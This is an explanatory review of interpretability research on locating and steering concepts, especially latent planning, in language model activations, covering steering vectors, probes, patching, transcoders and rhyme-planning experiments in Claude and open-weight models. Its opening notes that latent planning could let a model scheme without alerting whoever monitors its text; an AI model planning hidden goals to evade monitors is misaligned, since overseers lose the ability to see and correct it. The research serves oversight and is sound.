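# Locating and steering planning and other high-level concepts in language model activations

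## What it means to plan, to localise a concept and to steer it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes each next word through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and no part of that arithmetic is labelled "goal" or "plan". To localise an abstract concept such as refusal, truthfulness or planning, researchers try to find where in those numbers the model represents it. To steer the model, they try to change what it writes by editing the numbers while it runs. Localising and steering are both part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

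Planning has drawn attention partly because it could weaken oversight. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use "latent planning" to mean planning that a model does in its activations without writing the plan down. They point out that a model able to do this could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text. Published findings differ on how much latent planning occurs, partly because research groups count different things as a plan.

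### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", and other models cut text differently, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a paper on making interpretability methods usable by non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

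h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention's output at layer ℓ) + (MLP's output at layer ℓ)

An activation is the list of numbers h_ℓ for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running total at a token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

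A plan can persist from one run of the model to the next without being written in the text. Attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a position's activations stay the same as the text grows. Each run starts from the text alone, but it recreates the same activations at earlier positions. Whatever the model computed at the end of a poem's first line therefore stays available to each word of the second, which is why so many experiments intervene at the end of a line or a question.

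### Deriving the steering vector

Steering rests on a guess about geometry, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite many counterexamples.

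Suppose it holds for the concept of interest. One collects prompts in which the concept is present and a comparable set in which it is absent, records the activation at the same layer and position in each, and averages the two sets. Subtracting gives

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent) = Σᵢ (āᵢ⁺ − āᵢ⁻) φᵢ

where āᵢ⁺ and āᵢ⁻ are the average strengths of direction i in the two sets. A direction that is equally strong in both cancels. The concept's own direction survives, and so does every other direction in which the two sets happen to differ. To steer, one adds a multiple of v to the activation during a run:

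h′ = h + αv

A toy model with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. All the values are invented.

| Prompt | Concept | Activation h | Score v · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | (3, 1, 0) | 10 |
| B | present | (5, 1, 2) | 16 |
| C | present | (4, 4, 1) | 16 |
| D | absent | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| E | absent | (0, 2, 2) | 2 |
| F | absent | (2, 0, 0) | 6 |

The mean with the concept is (4, 2, 1) and the mean without it is (1, 1, 1), so v = (3, 1, 0). Suppose the first number tracks the concept and the second tracks the length of the prompt. Prompts A to C were a little longer on average, so v also carries some length, and steering with v changes both. A new activation h = (1, 2, 2) has a score of 5. With α = 1 it becomes (4, 3, 2) and scores 15, well inside the range of prompts that have the concept. With α = 2 it becomes (7, 4, 2) and scores 25, higher than any real prompt in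 the table. Later layers then receive an input unlike anything the model normally produces, so odd output isn't necessarily evidence about the concept.

The method started from even less data. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) describes a vector made from two prompts, "Love" minus "Hate", which the experimenter rescales and adds at a chosen layer. With a wedding vector built the same way, the small model GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. Steering also reduced fluency. When the "Love" minus "Hate" vector steered a Llama model on text from an abusive web forum, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under another model, rose from 19.3 to 48.0.

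Steering vectors are now usually computed by averaging over many prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* and propose that α changes the prior odds the model gives to a concept, while examples in the prompt supply evidence. The two effects add up on a logarithmic scale, so the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first and then shifting sharply. Their fitted curves correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data from Llama-3.1-8B. If they are right, a vector that seems to do nothing at one strength may work at a slightly higher one, so testing it at a single value of α gives little evidence of whether it works.

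### Reading, swapping and removing

Unlike a steering vector, which changes a model, a probe only reads from it. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to predict some property. The scores in the table can already serve as one, since counting the concept as present whenever v · h exceeds 8 classifies all six prompts correctly. But a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the property, as length accompanies the concept above, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. One check that Barez and colleagues recommend is to retrain the probe on random labels and see how far its accuracy falls. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

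*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes, as normally used, recover concepts ("cat") and not propositions ("the cat sat on the mat"), and that it is unclear how to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are. This is a particular difficulty for studying planning. A probe that finds "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse does not distinguish "the next line will end in rabbit" from "rabbits are a likely topic".

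Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular activation by replacing it with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its activations are saved. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough of what distinguishes the two prompts to change the output.

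The direction of an activation swap determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If an output requires both component A and component B, damaging A breaks the output, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but damaging A changes nothing. Real models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads take over part of the job, about 70% of it in one study that the paper cites.

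Patching also traces only the difference between the chosen prompts. Swapping activations between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts can reveal where the model represents which landmark is in question, but not the machinery both prompts share, such as whatever marks the answer as a place. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about the same model can also depend on the metric and on how the prompt is corrupted.

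Ablation removes something instead of swapping it. The crude version sets an activation to zero. A gentler one replaces it with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. To remove a single direction, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Removing the component along (3, 1, 0) from the toy activation (1, 2, 2) gives (1, 2, 2) − (5/10)(3, 1, 0) = (−0.5, 1.5, 2), whose score is exactly 0. If the behaviour then disappears, the model probably depended on the removed component, though removal can also damage neighbouring concepts or push the model out of its normal range. The behaviour may also survive even if the model normally uses that component, because a redundant copy of the information can replace it.

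### Splitting activations into features

All these methods require the researcher to name the concept beforehand. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce candidates without that. They answer to a problem with single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model packs more concepts into an activation than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from it:

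z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Its training rewards a close match between ĥ and h and penalises many non-zero entries in z. Each entry that responds to a recognisable concept is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. A transcoder uses the same formulas but predicts an MLP's output from its input. It therefore stands in for a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes a state. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders with 163,840 entries each for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, a researcher can calculate how much one feature directly adds to another and draw the result as a circuit, a graph that runs from the input words to the output.

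People or programs name a feature by looking at which texts activate it most and which tokens it promotes. The name is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by zeroing or amplifying the feature. The rebuilt activation never matches the original perfectly, and the circuit calculation treats attention patterns as fixed, so it misses effects that work by redirecting attention. A missing feature is also hard to interpret. In a task whose answers included numbers above 3, Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1 and, less often, for 2 and 3, but could not tell whether the models lacked representations of the larger numbers or the transcoders had failed to pick them up.

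### Three things called planning

With these tools a researcher can look for "planning", but the word covers three things that need different evidence.

Planned content is the output a plan is meant to produce. When Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is", the planned content is the word "accountant", and features for that word are active before the model has written "an".

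The planning process is the computation that forms, compares or revises plans. A model routing a delivery across a map, for example, might internally compare a northern road with a southern one and reject whichever is blocked. Finding the delivery address in its activations would not show that it had made this comparison. Hanna and Ameisen object that most earlier work on latent planning looks for evidence of a goal and not for reasoning towards it.

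Agentic disposition is a tendency to act towards a goal instead of asking or deferring. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model that had asked the user for help 78% of the time, and it then ran code or searched the web instead. This disposition differs from planning, because a model can act without asking even when it has no plan beyond its next command, and one that plans carefully can still stop to ask at every step.

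A "planning vector" could refer to any of these, depending on which prompts are used for the two averages. Subtracting the average activation on lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average on lines that rhyme with "pain" gives a vector for planned content. Subtracting the average on transcripts in which an agent asks from the average on transcripts in which it acts gives a vector for disposition. The process is the hardest to isolate. A vector made by contrasting passages in which a model lays out steps with passages in which it does not might capture the computation, or only the style of text that talks about steps. The wedding vector made the model talk about weddings, and a vector from prompts about planning may likewise only make a model talk about plans. A vector's name doesn't establish what it represents either. Yap made vectors for five differently named traits, and all of them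 mainly moved the model along the same axis of acting versus deferring.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning fairly exactly. They consider a model that has read n tokens and holds a representation of some later word or concept t. Forward planning means that this representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so preparing only the next token does not count. Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to write intervening words that prepare for, or "license", t. Latent planning requires both.

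*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms more loosely. It defines forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of later tokens, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. It adds a causal requirement only for what it calls successful planning, where the intermediate words must also make the goal more likely. Two examples from Hanna and Ameisen show why the causal requirement belongs in the definition of planning itself.

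If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe at the token "2" could predict the "8" three tokens later, and numbers much further ahead. But "8" is predictable there only because it is a fixed function of "2", and a model that adds two to the last number needs no representation of "8" until it reaches "6". Erasing any trace of "8" at "2" should leave the sequence unchanged, so the example fails the test for forward planning even though the probe would score perfectly. Probes can predict later tokens in this way in any text that follows a regular enough pattern.

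"The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case because it may meet part of the definition. A model may well retrieve "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" and hold it until it has to write the name two tokens later. If ablating that early representation stops the model from writing "Austin", forward planning has occurred. For backward planning, the representation would also have to cause the word "is". It probably doesn't, because "is" follows "The capital of Texas" whether or not the model has retrieved the city.

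The accountant sentence is different because only the planned noun determines whether the word before it should be "a" or "an". An experimenter can therefore suppress the "accountant" features and check whether "an" becomes less likely. In a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme constrains a whole line, because the line has to lead up to it. Neither case requires the model to compare several candidate endings, since it could meet both conditions with one goal and a learned habit of writing towards it. A positive result therefore supports the claim that the model represents planned content and uses it, but leaves open whether the model plans in the richer sense.

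### Readable, used, confined

Claims about where a plan is located in a model vary in strength. The weakest is that information about the plan can be read at a given place, a stronger one is that the model uses the information from there, and the strongest is that the information is found only there.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A small probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B and close to 0.6 for the best Qwen-3 models. They then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in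 most cases the animal did not change at all. So the information was readable at the last token, but the choice of animal mostly did not depend on it there. This does not rule out a plan elsewhere, because the replacement left the earlier tokens of the story untouched and the model could still use them directly. However, the continuations give some reason to doubt that there was a plan. Descriptions such as "small, curious" could fit almost any animal, so the words before the noun showed little sign of preparing for it.

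Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, and the kind of intervention limits what we can conclude. A successful patch at a late layer may identify only a point the information passes through, because the copied activation already contains the results of earlier computation. If steering by adding v changes the output, later layers respond to v at that position, but the unsteered model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Ablating the direction, or patching in naturally occurring values, comes closer to testing what the model normally does.

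Confinement is much harder to establish, because it requires evidence about every other part of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a suitable test for a whole circuit, which is to corrupt every component outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and check that the behaviour survives. One would also want to damage the proposed place and check that the behaviour disappears. Few steering studies attempt either test. Maar and colleagues could steer a rhyme from the line break in some models, but somewhat less effectively than from the word before it. They conjecture that information flows directly from that word to the next line, bypassing the edit at the line break. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads made a model as truthful as edits to heads selected using probes. A successful edit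 therefore shows that the place gives control over the behaviour, but other places may give just as much.

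## The planned rhyme in Claude and in open-weight models

A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the second line has to make sense and also rhyme with the first. A model could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only when the line was about to end. Or it could choose an ending before writing the first word and then build the line towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does, expecting to find that the model, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, improvises.

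### "Rabbit" before the line begins

They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the last word, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to later layers as well as its own. They then worked back from the output "rabbit" to the features that had promoted it.

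Much of the circuit sat on the line break, after the model had read the first line but before it had written any of the second. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound. These in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The circuit therefore contained both the sound and particular words with that sound, but most later experiments could change only the sound.

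A circuit like this describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model switched to the other candidate and wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also inject a word the model had not been considering. Injecting a "green" feature from a different poem made "green" the likely last word.

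They repeated a combined edit, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", at each token of the prompt in turn. The edit changed the final word only when applied at the line break. Suppression should have little effect elsewhere, since the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there. The injection result is more informative, because "green" can be added at any token, yet adding it at the other tokens had no effect.

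The results so far show forward planning. Backward planning also requires the "rabbit" features to influence the words leading up to the rhyme, which the experimenters checked at the word "like". In the circuit for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model replace the comparison with a transition that suited "habit". When the model rewrote the entire second line, with 500 samples per intervention, the structure of the line changed to reach the new ending.

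They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

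The 70% measures how often the line ends with an inserted word, whether or not the model had planned a word of its own at the line break. It is not the share of poems that the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also caution that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish cases where it worked. The couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

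### Editing a description of the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model. They used a tool that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English and then turns that text back into an activation. Anthropic also uses the tool to audit models before release.

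A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and produces a list of numbers ĥ. Training reduces the distance between ĥ and the original:

z = V(h),  ĥ = R(z),  error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

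The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original activation. The reconstructor receives only the text, so a close reconstruction means the text carries much of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the reconstructions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

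This objective does not reward text for being true or even readable. To keep the verbalizer writing English, the researchers first fine-tuned both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. The descriptions still contain made-up claims. For the couplet, some refer to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which does not exist. In tests on other texts, claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But those tests covered only claims about the input, which a reader can check against the text. Checking a claim about what the model is going to write requires an experiment.

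At the line break after "grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's activation returned to rabbits again and again. The researchers rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results is a steering vector:

v = R(edited z) − R(original z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

As with averaged sets of prompts, whatever the two descriptions share largely cancels, leaving the change of animal. Here α is the size of the edit relative to the length of the activation, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation.

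The researchers added the vector only at the line break, at one layer. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, at roughly equal rates. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and the researchers estimated that the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some outputs were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit changed the ending without giving the model a new plan that fit the rhyme.

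Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one their autoencoder reads, be spread over several tokens, or be reproduced imperfectly by the reconstructor. A second experiment gives the first suggestion some support. They replaced the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding a difference. This did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan. Nobody has located the corresponding layer in Opus 4.6, so the wrong layer is a plausible reason for the failure. The reconstruction also leaves out whatever the text did not capture, and Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three Claude models they studied.

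They also point out a weakness in the test. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may have made "mouse" a more likely output with no plan involved.

### One token, ten rhyme families, 23 models

The Claude results come from closed models and from tools that are expensive to build. Maar and colleagues asked whether the much simpler method of averaging and subtracting would find the same thing in open-weight models. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

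They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or with "night", and did not steer with transcoder features. For each family, they computed the average activation over 85 first lines and kept 20 others for testing. To steer from one family to another, they multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added it at a single layer to a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line without further intervention. They kept the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of families, so the results reflect the most effective steering they found.

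In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions (those not yet trained to follow instructions) of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards words like "night", it began with the same two words and continued "bathed in a golden light".

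To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model that wrote the second line fill in the missing word. For example, if the model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick", it would now see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If those words lead up to an "-ick" rhyme, the model should supply one more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes. All 23 models passed this regeneration test. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyming word.

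The end of the first line can influence a word in the middle of the second. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the experimenters traced much of this influence to two attention heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. They looked at places where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. After "enduring", for instance, the unsteered model prefers "every trick" and the steered model prefers "sun and rain". They compared the model's scores for the first word of each version, here "every" and "sun". Then they removed the steering vector and patched in only the two heads' outputs from the steered run.

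| First line ends in | Unsteered / steered continuation | Unsteered score | Steered score | Two heads patched | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reddish brick | every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| a striking pain | in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| a bird's wing | where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| majestic height | day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

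A positive score favours the steered continuation. In the first row, steering moved the score by 8.08 and the two heads alone moved it by 7.21, or 89% as much. In the last row, the heads recovered 66% of the shift, but the score stayed below zero and so still favoured the original continuation. The range of 59% to 93% comes from four couplets, all from one model, so it is not an estimate for rhymes in general.

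The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break from every position in the second line, so the rhyme is available from the start of the second line. In these examples, however, the heads significantly affect the next word only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information from the heads into a preference for particular words.

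Differences in the length of the steering vector make models harder to compare. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reran this kind of steering on three models and found lengths from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier makes edits of very different sizes. If a model responds weakly to a multiplier of 1.5, the reason may be a smaller edit rather than a weaker plan.

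### Readable in many models, used in one

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan was at the line break, while most of the open models responded only to steering at the word before it. Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?* using 14 models, the largest of which were Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They tested separately whether a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break and whether the model uses those activations to produce the rhyme.

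Each model completed 1,200 couplets, and linear classifiers were trained on 1,000 of them to predict the rhyme word from activations at different tokens. The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better. In the large models, they also beat probes on the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

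This advantage of the line break over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, models up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest ones did. Taken alone, the probe results would suggest that larger models in all three families form a plan at the line break.

Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, using words with similar meanings but different sounds ("doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "fright" and "fear"). While the model processed one version, they patched in a single activation from the other, and counted how often the finished couplet rhymed with the other version's last word. In one successful case, a line ending in "doom" led to "heard a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

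In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the couplets took the other rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Up to about layer 30, the rhyme depends on the last word's activation. By then the model has copied the information used for the rhyme to the line break, so later edits to the last word no longer change it. The 63% comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the change of position is better established than the exact figure.

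None of the other models showed a handoff. Replacing the activation at every layer at once makes the contrast plain:

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice the size of Gemma 3 27B, so scale alone does not explain which models use the line break, and Ma and Rui do not know what does. They repeated the comparison with steering vectors and found the same pattern. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40. It had no visible effect in the other two large models. Control edits with an all-zero activation or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the other rhyme.

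They also found which attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. They ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the first line's last word, then patched the top few together. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme in 46% of couplets. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word's activation, recorded the five heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. This produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% as often as replacing the entire activation at the best layer. Five randomly chosen heads never produced it. The pair of heads in Gemma 2 9B instead carries the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second.

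Maar and colleagues could steer from the line break in Gemma 2 9B as well as in Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test any Gemma 2 model, so "only Gemma 3 27B" means only that model among their 14. Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and plan well when they prevented later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word before it. Blocking both seriously impaired its rhyming and planning. This model therefore normally gets its rhyme from the line break, but can use the last word instead.

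### A plan, or a changed cue?

The effect of steering at the last word of the first line has a simpler explanation than planning. A vector that shifts the rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain" is, at that token, largely the difference between words like "brick" and words like "pain". Adding it may make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "pain". The model would then rhyme with "pain" even if it planned nothing and only looked back for the sound when the second line was nearly finished.

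Several results fit this account. Steering at the last word tends to work in early layers, where an activation still mainly reflects which word it belongs to. According to the patching results, the large Qwen and Llama models depend on that word throughout. The patches at the last word face the same objection as the steering, because they replace "fright" with "fear" and the model rhymes with "fear". Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen-3 writes couplets, a circuit retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line only near the end of the second. For most of the open models, successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence about whether they plan.

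The regeneration test still holds because it does not depend on steering. If a model chose its rhyme only at the last word, the words before it would lead no more to "trick" than to "rain". In all 23 models, those words led more toward the cued rhyme, but the models may not have looked far ahead. Writing "sun and rain" requires a model to anticipate "rain" only two words early, which it could do by consulting the cue near the end of the line. The test shows that the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, but not that the model had chosen it at the line break.

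The results of steering and patching at the line break also hold up, in the models where these methods work. An edit there can't affect earlier tokens, so it leaves the activations of the line's last word unchanged and can't alter how the model reads that word. It must either change information the model has already carried forward or insert information that later tokens use in its place.

Maar and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also active on the line break after the first line, when the rhyme was still to be written, but not on the one after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so if the model were only copying that sound forward, the feature should have been active on both line breaks. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond this way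 at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there. Gemma 2 9B seems to store the sound that the next line must end on, but this does not show that it has already chosen a word.

To test whether these models also choose the word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light". The two words rhyme, so a vector between them cannot work by changing the sound. Applied at the line break, the vector shifted the probability of the intended word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, much less than steering between rhyme families did. Even this effect may come from a difference in topic. They built the vector from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and one set probably had more about darkness and the other more about brightness.

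The evidence that a model plans a specific word, and not only a rhyme sound, is strongest in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In most of the 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word itself. If the "green" feature had only given the model a new sound to match, lines should have ended in "seen" or "between" as readily as in "green". Suppressing "rabbit" features that the model had activated on its own also made it end the line with "habit" instead, although the cue was the same.

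The injections might also just make a word more likely wherever it can appear, a doubt that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise about "mouse". Jacopin's main experiments illustrate this effect. They injected features for a rhyme word into three open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters at a line break, just before the model composed the last line of a four-line poem. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the injection, but the line did not end with the injected rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the sound that the poem called for.

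In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the injected word appeared only at the end of the line, after words that suited it, such as "the meadow's verdant". Simply making the word more likely does not explain that. The Opus 4.6 result is harder to interpret. The edit was at the line break and the endings changed, but "mouse" and "house" were both in the edited text and rhyme with each other. The vector could have carried a planned word, a new sound or a push towards two particular words. The muddled lines fit the third possibility at least as well as the first.

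The small models' failure might have come from the choice of features, since Jacopin selected them for the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin therefore ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it, and replaced one poem's whole activation at the line break, at every layer, with the other's. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily produce. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so some information about the last word had reached that position, but the model did not take its rhyme from there. Jacopin reads this as limiting how far the Claude result extends, not as refuting it. It is still unknown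 how large a model has to be before the whole result appears, including features for a planned word at the line break.

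## Stricter tests of planning in sentences, couplets and code

Backward planning is hard to test in verse because few of the words in a line depend on exactly how it will rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen therefore started with sentences in which a single short word depends on the planned word. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first write "an".

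### The article before "accountant"

They collected 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, 353 of which call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Recall for "an" is the share of "an" sentences in which the model's top prediction is "an". In a second task, which used subtraction, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is" because the number that follows is 1. Other remainders call for "are".

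| Qwen-3 model | Recall for "a" | Recall for "an" | Recall for "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | above 0.8 | zero (always predict "a") | fail |
| 4B | above 0.8 | partial | just below chance |
| 8B | above 0.8 | partial, higher than 4B | perfect |
| 14B | above 0.8 | above 0.8 | perfect |

The small models can work out the answer, but they fail because they do not use it in time to choose the verb. When the experimenters supplied the right verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

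In Qwen-3 14B, the early "accountant" features activate other features that promote "an". To find planning features like the "accountant" ones automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the last token of the prompt and tied to the planned word. A feature counted as tied to the word if it promoted the word directly, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. These seem to be the model's ordinary features for the word, with nothing to mark it as still to come.

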